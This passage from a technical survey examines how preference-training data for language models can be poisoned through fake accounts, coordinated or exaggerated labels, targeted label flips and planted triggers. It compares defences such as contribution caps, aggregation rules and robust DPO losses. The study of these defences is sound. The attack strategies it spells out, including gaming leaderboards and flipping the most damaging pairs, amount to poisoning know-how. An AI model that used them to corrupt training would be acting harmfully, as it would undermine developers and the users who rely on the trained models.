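The last term is the cost of learning to recognise the model, which was $440 in their set-up and nearly the whole cost without defences. Someone trying to influence training may not have to pay this, because they can rate answers without identifying a rival model.

Identity checks, such as tying each login to a phone number or an established social media profile, raise $c_{\text{account}}$. Most honest users already have one of these, while an attacker needs one for every fake account. But people may give different feedback if they aren't anonymous. Rate limits lower $m$, so an attacker needs more accounts. Requiring users to solve a bot-detection puzzle before each vote raises $c_{\text{action}}$.

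The developer can also look for accounts that vote differently from everyone else. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this method caught an attacker who voted at random on pairs that did not include the target model, but missed one who copied the public ranking on those pairs. Publishing slightly altered scores exposed the copying but made the ranking less accurate. The researchers concede that no defence can fully stop an attacker who can pay many real people to vote.

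Accounts can also build a misleading history. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, which publishes a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Fake accounts could rate other notes to appear politically diverse, then all support the same note. In simulations on real data, fewer than 10 such ratings could get up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes published. A developer who trusts accounts because their past ratings differ could be misled in the same way.

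### Experts and small groups

A heavy contributor may be the only person who knows the subject. Suppose the data contains 300 pairs about medicine doses, and one pharmacist supplied 240 of them. An overall cap of 100 pairs per person leaves 160 in total, and the pharmacist's share falls only from 80% to 63%. A dishonest account could stay within the same cap and still supply 83% of the feedback on another subject, by giving 100 false pairs where everyone else combined has given 20.

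User-level differential privacy restricts experts even more, because it is designed to keep a model from reliably learning anything that only a few people can teach. The limit that prevents three colluders from raising an outcome's probability from 0.1% to above 2% also prevents three pharmacists from doing so when they are right.

Some private methods exclude minorities more directly. At each step, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm compares users' average gradients, drops any user whose gradient is close to those of fewer than half the batch, and stops if the gradients differ too much overall. Suppose a batch contains two groups, with similar gradients within each group but not between them. Under the algorithm's thresholds, and ignoring the noise in its test, a minority of up to about 11% loses all its influence, and a larger one stops the training. Chua and colleagues examined a related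 algorithm and found that users' gradients in their datasets differed far too much for it to be useful.

A cap within each subject deals with both the pharmacist and the dishonest account. If other people have supplied $R$ pairs on a subject, and no one may supply more than a share $s$ of it, then one person's limit is

$$n\le\frac{s}{1-s}\,R$$

For general conversation, with 5,000 pairs from others and a limit of 2%, one person may give up to 102 pairs. For medicine doses, the developer could raise the limit to 50%, which would let the pharmacist give 60 pairs, as many as everyone else combined. The dishonest account could give only 20 pairs on its chosen subject. The method in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* also allows a different cap for each person, so the developer could give verified experts a higher cap in their own field.

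Even a 50% limit discards 180 of the pharmacist's 240 pairs, which are probably the best feedback available on the subject. If a second pharmacist contributed pairs too, the developer could keep more of the first one's. The second pharmacist could also check a random sample of the first one's work. If 60 randomly chosen pairs contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rest are wrong, and has a good reason to keep them all.

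The developer should assign pairs to subjects, since an attacker could mislabel them. An overall cap is also necessary. With 20 subjects and a limit of 50 pairs in each, one account could plant the same trigger in 1,000 pairs, four times the number of documents that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest a related defence for rankings. An attacker can raise a model's rank by sending many prompts in a language it handles well, even if every vote is sincere. Grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight would prevent this but make small groups more attractive targets for fake accounts. In a dataset of 100,000 votes in 40 languages, ten fake votes normally carry 0.01% of the weight. If every language counts equally and one has only 20 honest votes, ten fake votes in that language carry 0.83%, about 80 times as much. A developer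 who increases the weight of a small group therefore needs stricter identity checks for that group.

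## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

Capping how many labels each person supplies doesn't determine what to do when the labels conflict. A developer who trains on all of them together is already applying a rule for resolving the conflict, often without realising it.

### What pooling does

Suppose labeller $i$ supplies $n_i$ of the $n$ labels and prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p_i$. The expected share of labels favouring $y_1$ is then

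$$\bar p=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,p_i$$

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained on pooled labels serves people as well, on average, as one that answers each question by picking a labeller at random and copying their choice. People who provided more labels are more likely to be picked. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training.

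An annotator's weight also depends on their consistency. Suppose two annotators each label 100 choices between a blunt and a gentle answer. One always picks the blunt answer, and the other picks the gentle one 60 times. The pooled labels favour the blunt answer by 140 to 60, because the second annotator's 40 blunt choices offset 40 of their 60 gentle ones.

With more than two responses, pooling can even overrule a majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. For $m$ responses, the Borda count of response $a$ is

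$$B(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b}P(a\succ b)$$

where a response counts as beating itself half the time. The proof assumes unlimited labels and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

Suppose 60% of labellers rank a blunt answer first, a gentle one second and a vague one third, while 40% rank them gentle, vague, blunt. The blunt answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.57. The gentle answer beats the blunt one only 40% of the time but always beats the vague one, so its Borda count is 0.63. The reward model therefore scores the gentle answer highest, although 60% of people prefer the blunt one. Without the vague answer, the blunt one would have scored highest.

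Pooling also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 20, users gain 3.2 units on average, but 80% of them will label the response that omits the grant as better. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

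A developer can at least detect such disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 77% on its harmlessness data. When they merged the two datasets without recording which dataset each label came from, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that the labels followed different criteria.

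### Other ways to combine scores

A developer who knows which labeller gave each label can fit a separate reward $r_i$ to each labeller, or $r_g$ to each group, and choose how to combine the rewards.

| Rule | Combined score | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per group | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g r_g(y)$ | Who belongs to which of the $G$ groups |
| Weight by reliability | $\sum_i w_i r_i(y)\,/\sum_i w_i$ | How reliable each labeller is, $w_i$ |
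| Worst-off group | $\min_g r_g(y)$ | Who belongs to which group |
| Median | $\mathrm{median}\,(r_1(y),\dots,r_k(y))$ | Which labels came from each of the $k$ labellers |

The rules differ in how they respond to an extreme score. Suppose five labellers score a response 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and the last one then changes their score.

| Rule | Original scores | Last labeller reports 10 | Last labeller reports −10 |
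|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 0.4 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.1 | −10 |

When labellers' scores are combined by taking the median, a labeller who wants a higher result can't raise it by exaggerating, because their score is already above the median. Taking the lowest score also limits the effect of inflated praise, but it gives every labeller a veto.

When annotators compare answers, the developer infers scores like 10 from their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 10 means an annotator prefers one response about 22,000 times for every time they prefer the other. But if an annotator's choices are perfectly one-sided, the fitted score has no upper limit unless the developer sets one, so a few hundred labels can produce an extreme score.

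### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the policy to maximise the average reward of whichever group it currently serves worst:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

If nobody has recorded the groups, the method infers them from the labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own users, and repeats. The developer must choose the number of groups in advance.

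The experiments used GPT-4 to simulate users with different tastes. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then compared the trained models with the original on 50 prompts, judging the answers by each group's taste. In one of three experiments, pooling labels at a ratio of ten to one gave win rates of 55% by the majority's taste and 45% by the minority's. MaxMin achieved 58% and 60%, but it learned from evenly split groups, so it is fairer to compare it with pooling at one to one, which gave 56% and 52%. Across the three experiments, MaxMin beat this balanced pooling by 1 to 8 points, and in two of them balancing the groups accounted for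 most of the minority's improvement. Equal weighting may therefore provide much of the benefit without giving any group a veto.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related rule that needs no groups. They scored each response at the 1st percentile of its predicted range of scores. For prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the cautious version. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. This worked because the objections came from people labelling for safety. The same rule would let a small group block any answer it consistently rated low.

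### When labellers misreport

A rule is *strategyproof* if no labeller can get a result they like better by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither MaxMin nor a method based on average welfare is strategyproof.

I have given the answers in the MaxMin example two concrete features, brevity and warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, and answer B has 0.75 units of brevity and no warmth.

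Labeller 1 values only brevity, while Labeller 2 values brevity and warmth at half strength each. A is worth 0.5 to each labeller, and B is worth 0.75 to Labeller 1 and 0.375 to Labeller 2, so MaxMin picks A. If Labeller 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A appears to be worth nothing to them. MaxMin then picks B, and Labeller 1 gains 0.25 by lying.

When judgments are averaged, one labeller can ruin the result for everyone. Suppose ten labellers each value answer A at 0.1, for a total of 1, and an eleventh gets nothing from it. Answer B is worth almost nothing to anyone, but it has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to value that feature at slightly more than 1, B wins. This works only if the method accepts a preference from one person that is as strong as the other ten combined. Limiting each person's preferences to about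 the strength of honest ones would prevent it in this example.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that exaggerating also helps labellers under ordinary pooling. In their model, reporting an even stronger preference always helps more, so there is no best report. When labellers can only pick one of two answers, they exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their real preferences warrant. The annotator who picked the gentle answer 60 times out of 100 could pick it every time, which would cut the pool's support for bluntness from 70% to 50%. The gain shrinks as labellers become more decisive, and it disappears if everyone always picks the answer they prefer.

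That limit applies only if the model's answers keep the same proportions as the labels. Training the model towards the highest-scoring answer brings back the incentive to lie. In the Borda example, the blunt answer would win if just over a third of its supporters falsely marked the vague answer as better than the gentle one.

### The price of ruling out manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable total welfare. In their proof, they treat responses as candidates in an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, a voting rule with no element of chance and at least three possible winners is strategyproof only if one voter dictates the result.

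Letting a dictator decide can lose most of the possible welfare. Suppose one answer is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the other nine labellers, while another is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The dictator's choice yields about a tenth of the possible welfare. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help if each labeller has a different favourite and all ten share a second choice that is almost as good, because no dictator would pick it.

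This is a worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the random-dictator rule on people's choices in four areas, including kidney allocation and chatbot answers, and found that it lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. The rule does best where people broadly agree.

Payments are another way to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes for questions with no correct answer to check against. One, output agreement, pays people when their answers match. That discourages careless labelling, but it also gives someone with a minority view a reason to guess what the majority will say.

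### The median of separately fitted rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method accepts a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results:

1. Fit a separate reward to each labeller's comparisons, as a list of weights on $d$ features.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each labeller, given how few labels they supplied.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers.
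4. Choose the policy that scores best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

With $n$ comparisons per labeller, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying}\lesssim\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{lost welfare}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The numbers $\kappa$ and $\kappa^*$ are larger when a labeller's comparisons reveal less about the features that matter. Quadrupling each person's labels halves the limit on what a liar can gain. But if the number of labellers doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep the last term from growing. In the dataset of 3,603 annotators described earlier, the median annotator contributed only 26 conversations.

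The method also needs a model that can adjust every feature independently, but real features often conflict. For example, it's hard to make an answer both shorter and more thorough. The welfare guarantee also relies on the median preference approaching the mean as the number of labellers grows. That holds if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in the Pell Grant example, where the median stays at −1 and the mean at 3.2 however many students take part. The median is hard to shift by exaggerating because it doesn't reflect how strong preferences are, but this also means it gives no extra weight to a minority that really does have more at stake.

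### Judging users by which model they prefer

Weighting people's judgments by reliability requires a way to measure reliability. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting workers' weights over time so that they gain more long-term influence by giving honest feedback than by misreporting. Chatbot users are harder to assess, because they write their own prompts and nobody else labels the same answers.

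Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 does so with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\,\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big)$$

With $\mu=0.9$, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 90% of the time, and one who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from their record and drops the least attentive users.

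Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, using a reward model to supply the attentive choices. They kept the top 80% of users and trained a model on their labels with DPO. In four tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73%, and 67% to 68%. When both answers came from the same model, attentive and careless users looked alike, so filtering didn't help.

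The simulated users were careless but not hostile. As on Community Notes, an attacker could build a good record, here by judging 45 pairs honestly, and then use the other five to promote a false claim. The method could also drop a careful user who prefers something about the weaker model's style, such as its shorter answers. Comparing users only with others who ask similar questions would reduce that risk but not remove it.

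### A minority or a hostile group

Giving a small group extra weight also makes it a more attractive target for fake accounts, as with the language groups in the previous section. MaxMin goes further than equal weighting, because even a tiny group determines the direction of training whenever it is the worst off. That extra weight may get low-income students information they need, but it also gives a few dozen coordinated accounts an easy way to change the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose grant example supports giving strong preferences more weight, also warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

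A compromise is to maximise average welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. If $U_i$ is person $i$'s welfare, $w_i$ their weight and $b_i$ their floor, the developer solves

$$\max_\pi\sum_i w_i U_i(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_i(\pi)\ge b_i\ \text{for every } i$$

A person gets extra weight only if they would otherwise fall below the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the chatbot preferences of 2,387 annotators. Without floors, pooling left some people worse off than if the model had chosen answers at random. Floors prevented losses beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people. Those people may have unusual needs or may have labelled dishonestly, and their comparisons alone are not enough to tell which.

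Setting each person's floor as a fraction of the most they could gain prevents one kind of manipulation. Someone who reports every preference ten times as strongly multiplies both their apparent loss and their floor by ten, so the constraint doesn't change. But they can still lie about which answers harm them.

A developer needs evidence from outside the disputed labels to tell a minority from a hostile group. One test is recruiting new people from the same background through a channel the group doesn't control. If 80% of the original group chose an answer and only 30% of 50 newcomers do, the gap is far larger than the newcomers' margin of error, which is about 13 points. This test works only if the group is defined by something other than its labels, such as income or language. If an algorithm found the group by clustering similar choices, the developer has no independent way to recruit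 more members.

Evidence about consequences can also help. For example, a developer can check whether students who read about the grant then apply for it, which would show that the students have a stake in the answer.

It also matters whom the group wants the model to treat differently. Low-income students would get most of what they need if the model mentioned the grant whenever a user's situation made it relevant. The developer can offer that narrower change and see whether it satisfies the group. An attacker who wants to influence everyone else would gain little from this change. However, a sincere group may also object to how the model treats others, for example when it repeats a slur against them.

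## Training on preference pairs when some labels are false

Some training labels will be false whichever rule a developer uses to combine people's judgments. The loss function determines how strongly each label affects the model. DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the policy's ranking, and a false label on a clear-cut question creates such a pair. Several alternative losses reduce that weight, but some that work well against random mistakes make deliberate falsification more effective.

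### Clipping the gradient

Most training code already clips gradients. It averages the gradients in a batch, and if the average $g$ is longer than a limit $C$, it shrinks $g$ to that length:

$$g\leftarrow g\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Clipping the batch gradient shrinks every pair's contribution by the same factor, so if false labels account for 40% of a step, they still account for 40% after clipping.

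Per-example clipping applies the formula to each pair's gradient before averaging, much as per-user clipping does for each user. This makes the pulls of different pairs more equal, but not by enough. Suppose all pairs have feature differences $v$ of the same length, and the limit is half of the greatest possible pull. Clipping then reduces the pull of a false pair at $z=-3$ from 95% of the maximum to 50%, which is still ten times the 5% pull of a correct pair at $z=3$.

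Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, proved that this remaining pull can leave a linear classifier no better than guessing when labels are flipped at random, even on data that a linear classifier could sort perfectly. When such a model is trained on one example at a time, clipping the gradient is equivalent to using a loss that rises in a straight line once the model's prediction is far from the label, so even a label far from the prediction keeps pulling on the model.

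Menon and colleagues clip only part of the gradient. Let $p=\sigma(z)$ be the probability that the model gives to the label. The pull $1-p$ is the product of two slopes. The slope of $-\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/p$ in size, and the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. They cap the first slope at a value $\tau$. When $p$ is below $1/\tau$, the pull becomes $\tau p(1-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as the label becomes less plausible. With $\tau=2$, the false pair at $z=-3$ has a pull of 9%.

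The test used image classifiers with randomly changed labels, and most evidence on clipping and false labels comes from image classification. Preferences differ from images because a picture of a cat has a correct label, while a preference that disagrees with the model's prediction may be a sincere minority view.

### What the robust preference losses assume

Write $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on one pair. *Label smoothing* treats every label as if it had a probability $\rho$ of being wrong:

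$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(z)+\rho\,\ell(-z)$$

With label smoothing, a preference pair's pull on the policy becomes $1-\rho-\sigma(z)$, where $\rho$ is the smoothing rate and $\sigma(z)$ is the probability the policy gives the label. At $\rho=0.1$, a falsely labeled pair at $z=-3$ still has a pull of 0.85. Smoothing mainly prevents overconfidence, because at this setting the pull reverses once the policy gives a label more than a 90% chance.

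Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(z)-\rho\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\rho}$$

This noise-corrected loss assumes that each label has the same known, independent probability $\rho$ of being flipped. Each pair's pull is $1-\sigma(z)+\rho/(1-2\rho)$, so every pair, including the false ones, pulls harder than in ordinary DPO. At $\rho=0.1$, the false pair's pull rises from 95% to 108%. Correct pairs gain the same amount and outnumber the false ones. If the flips really are random, the extra pull from correct pairs offsets the effect of the false labels, and the average gradient equals the one that clean data would give.

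Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume instead that false labels are rare. Their method, R³M, gives each pair its own correction term $\delta_i$, replaces $z_i$ by $z_i+\delta_i$, and charges $\lambda|\delta_i|$ for using it. The best correction is

$$\delta_i=\max\big(\log(1/\lambda-1)-z_i,\;0\big)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ the logarithm is zero, so the false pair at $z=-3$ gets a correction of 3, which brings its value to 0 and its pull to 50%. In general the pull is the smaller of $1-\sigma(z)$ and $\lambda$. R³M thus caps the factor $1-\sigma(z)$ as per-example clipping caps the whole gradient, and it leaves the same kind of constant pull that Menon and colleagues warned about.

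A third approach downweights doubtful pairs. One version multiplies each pair's gradient by $e^{-\ell(z)}$, the probability the policy gives to the label. This reduces the false pair's gradient to about 5% of its original size, before the method rescales all the weights. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a squared loss on the probability, $(1-\sigma(z))^2$, which has a similar effect because it can never exceed 1.

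The table compares these losses. The last column gives the support for the blunt answer that the policy implies once training settles, if 100 people label the same pair and 60 prefer the blunt answer while 40 prefer the gentle one.

| Loss | Pull at $z=3$ | Pull at $z=-3$ | Implied support after a 60:40 split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 60% |
| Label smoothing, $\rho=0.1$ | −0.05 | 0.85 | 58% |
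| Noise-corrected, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.17 | 1.08 | 63% |
| R³M, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Menon and colleagues' loss, $\tau=2$ | 0.05 | 0.09 | 75% |
| Downweighting by $e^{-\ell}$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | approaches 100% |
| Squared loss | 0.00 | 0.09 | 60% |

Most of these losses exaggerate the majority preference. Under downweighting, each step towards the blunt answer makes the 40 gentle labels less plausible and reduces their weight further, until they hardly count. That is the right outcome only if those labels are mistakes rather than sincere preferences. The squared loss is an exception because it ignores a single implausible label but still reproduces the split when many people give the same one.

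### The evidence for R³M

Bukharin and colleagues combined R³M with DPO to train Llama-2 7B on two existing preference datasets. They used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training, on 800 prompts per task. R³M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the gains are plausible but not certain. R³M made corrections for 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. It also outperformed DPO when the researchers flipped additional labels at random.

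R³M was also tested on simulated robots with a less random kind of error, in which the labels on the clearest comparisons were flipped. At the highest setting, which works out to a quarter of the labels, robots trained with R³M achieved 16% to 26% of the score possible with the true reward, compared with 8% to 21% for ordinary training. R³M did better on all three robots, but both methods performed poorly.

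The researchers also proved that R³M recovers the true reward if false labels are rare enough. But the theorem uses a penalty so high that every correction $\delta_i$ is zero. Raising $\delta_i$ by one unit improves the average fit to $n$ pairs by less than $1/n$ and adds a penalty of exactly $1/n$. The theorem therefore holds equally for ordinary training, which makes no corrections.

### Removing the pairs whose flips would matter most

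In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't try to guess which labels are false. Each pair gets an *impact score*

$$s_i=\beta\,\|v_i\|$$

which is how far the gradient would shift if someone flipped the label. The score is the same whether or not the label has already been flipped, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping it. *Trim-K* removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest, where $K$ is the developer's upper limit on the number of false labels. *Soft-Trim-K* keeps these pairs but multiplies the loss of the pair at rank $r$ by $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$. With the researchers' main settings, $K=48{,}000$ and $\tau=20{,}000$, the highest-scoring pair gets a weight of 0.09, and pairs near the cut-off get almost full weight.

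Both methods introduce two kinds of error. *Clean bias* is the change in the gradient caused by removing or downweighting pairs, even if every label is correct. The *surviving attack* is the effect of the false labels that remain. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score among $N$ pairs, the total error of Trim-K's gradient, compared with ordinary DPO on clean data, is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{clean bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}$$

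Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, $K$ is 500, the 500 highest scores are all 1.5, and the next highest is 0.8. Without any defence, 500 flips can shift the average gradient by at most 0.075. Trimming lowers that limit to 0.042 but adds a clean bias of up to 0.115, so the combined limit is 0.157.

This bound is never lower than the limit without trimming, $\sum_{j\le K} s_{(j)}/N$, because that sum is part of the first term. The actual clean bias is often much smaller than its limit, since the model can learn much the same thing from the remaining pairs as from the removed ones. But only experiments can show whether trimming helps.

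The main experiment used 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments. The researchers used a small text-embedding model to turn each response into 384 fixed features, then trained a log-linear policy on those features rather than fine-tuning a language model. They flipped 30% of the labels either at random, on the pairs with the highest impact scores, or on pairs chosen to push the policy towards a target. The table shows the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt, so lower is better. Some versions also penalize moving the parameters away from those of the reference model.

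| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Downweighting doubtful pairs | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

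Noise-corrected DPO was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, even though it was given the true flip rate. Under this method, flipping a label shifts its gradient by $1/(1-2\rho)$ times as much as in ordinary DPO, which is 2.5 times at $\rho=0.3$. Random shifts mostly cancel after the correction, but an attacker chooses flips whose shifts add up. Downweighting doubtful pairs also failed, because once the policy has begun to fit the false labels, the correctly labeled pairs that contradict them look doubtful and lose weight.

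Trim-K did very well when it removed exactly the pairs the attacker had flipped. Its remaining error of 0.018 was the same as when the researchers trimmed 48,000 pairs from clean data, so all of it came from discarding good labels. The targeted attacker chose pairs for their direction as well as their size, and Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did worse than no defence. The penalty worked much better, and adding trimming to it reduced the remaining error by a further 9%.

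Two methods designed for changes in the population of annotators did slightly better than penalised trimming against the targeted attack, at 0.103 and 0.107. But with no attack, they still ended up 0.09 to 0.10 away from the clean policy, compared with 0.069 for the penalty alone. Some of this robustness comes from learning less from all annotators' labels.

### When trimming costs more than it saves

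Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. These figures come from comparing only the two responses in each held-out pair, so they are not on the same scale as those in the previous table.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
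| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, penalised trimming at least doubled the error on every dataset. It was clearly better than ordinary DPO on all three datasets only when 20% or more of the labels were flipped, and almost all of that improvement came from the penalty. Trimming without the penalty never clearly helped. Trimming removes the pairs whose two responses differ most, and correct labels on those pairs are probably among the most informative.

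Choosing $K$ is also difficult. In another test, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels and used held-out pairs to choose between trimming nothing and trimming up to 32%. For Trim-K without the penalty, trimming nothing was the best choice in eight of nine runs. They could make this comparison only because they had a policy trained on clean labels, which a developer under attack would not have.

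For a real language model, the impact scores change during training. In a test with a tiny neural network on fixed features, recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced the error of penalised trimming from 0.115 to 0.106. The result is encouraging, but the guarantees don't cover this case.

### What theory promises when a share of the data is corrupted

In theoretical work on corruption, an attacker inspects the dataset and falsifies a share $\alpha$ of it. How good a policy can then be depends on *coverage*, meaning how much the comparisons reveal about the features that affect the reward.

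*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows for an attacker who can change responses as well as labels. Its method fits a reward model, keeps the share $1-\alpha$ of pairs whose labels are most probable under that model, refits the model to those pairs, and repeats. It then chooses a policy cautiously, allowing for error in the fitted reward. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) considers only false labels. Both papers assume that the reward or policy depends linearly on known features. The table shows how the limit on lost reward grows with $\alpha$ when data is plentiful.

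| Coverage of the comparisons | Mandal and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | slightly worse than $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Directions in which the desired policy differs from a reference policy | $\alpha^{1/4}$ | $\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
| A different condition on the desired policy's average features | $\sqrt{\alpha}$ | – |

More data doesn't remove these errors if the attacker's share stays the same. Where the limit scales with $\sqrt{\alpha}$, reducing the share of false labels from 1% to 0.01% lowers the limit only tenfold. DPO also needs data with broader coverage than the second row suggests. Zhou and colleagues get that row's result for a method that trains a reward model and then avoids responses whose reward is uncertain. Their guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover every policy that training could produce.

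The constants are too large for the limits to predict actual error. With full coverage, the error term is proportional to $\alpha/\xi$, where $\xi$ measures variation in the least-covered direction. For feature differences of length at most 1, $\xi$ is at most one divided by the number of features. With 384 features, $\alpha/\xi$ is therefore at least 3.8 if 1% of labels are false, and the error term multiplies this by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

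Without privacy noise, the loss that Zhou and colleagues analyse is the ordinary training loss. Their result therefore bounds how much false labels can harm ordinary training, but doesn't show that a special loss would reduce that harm.

Real language models are not linear. In *Square χPO*, Zhou and colleagues prove a limit proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ for much more general policies, provided the set of possible policies contains a suitable one. But their proof assumes a weaker attacker, who can change only a randomly selected set of labels. It doesn't cover an annotator who picks out the most damaging pairs.

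### Adding privacy noise to labels

A developer may want to hide individual labels even from its own staff. *Randomised response* does this by flipping each label with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ before the annotator sends it. At $\varepsilon=1$, that flips about 27% of labels. Because the developer knows this rate, the noise-corrected loss can undo the flips on average, by multiplying the signal in the labels by

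$$c(\varepsilon)=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

This is the factor $1/(1-2\rho)$ again. It is 2.2 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 20 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

The damage from false labels depends on whether they enter before or after the privacy noise is added. If 60% of annotators prefer the blunt answer, then at $\varepsilon=1$ the developer receives about 54.6% blunt labels and, after correcting for the noise, estimates 60%. An attacker who changes 1% of all labels from gentle to blunt before the noise is added raises the estimate to 61%. Making the same change afterwards raises the estimate to 62.2%, because the correction magnifies the change.

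Zhou and colleagues find the same difference in their guarantees for preference training. Corrupting labels after the noise is added multiplies the error term from false labels by $c(\varepsilon)$, while corrupting them before does not. They also report this difference in experiments with GPT-2 Large. In *Square χPO*, Zhou and colleagues get a smaller penalty, $\sqrt{c(\varepsilon)}$, against their weaker attacker.

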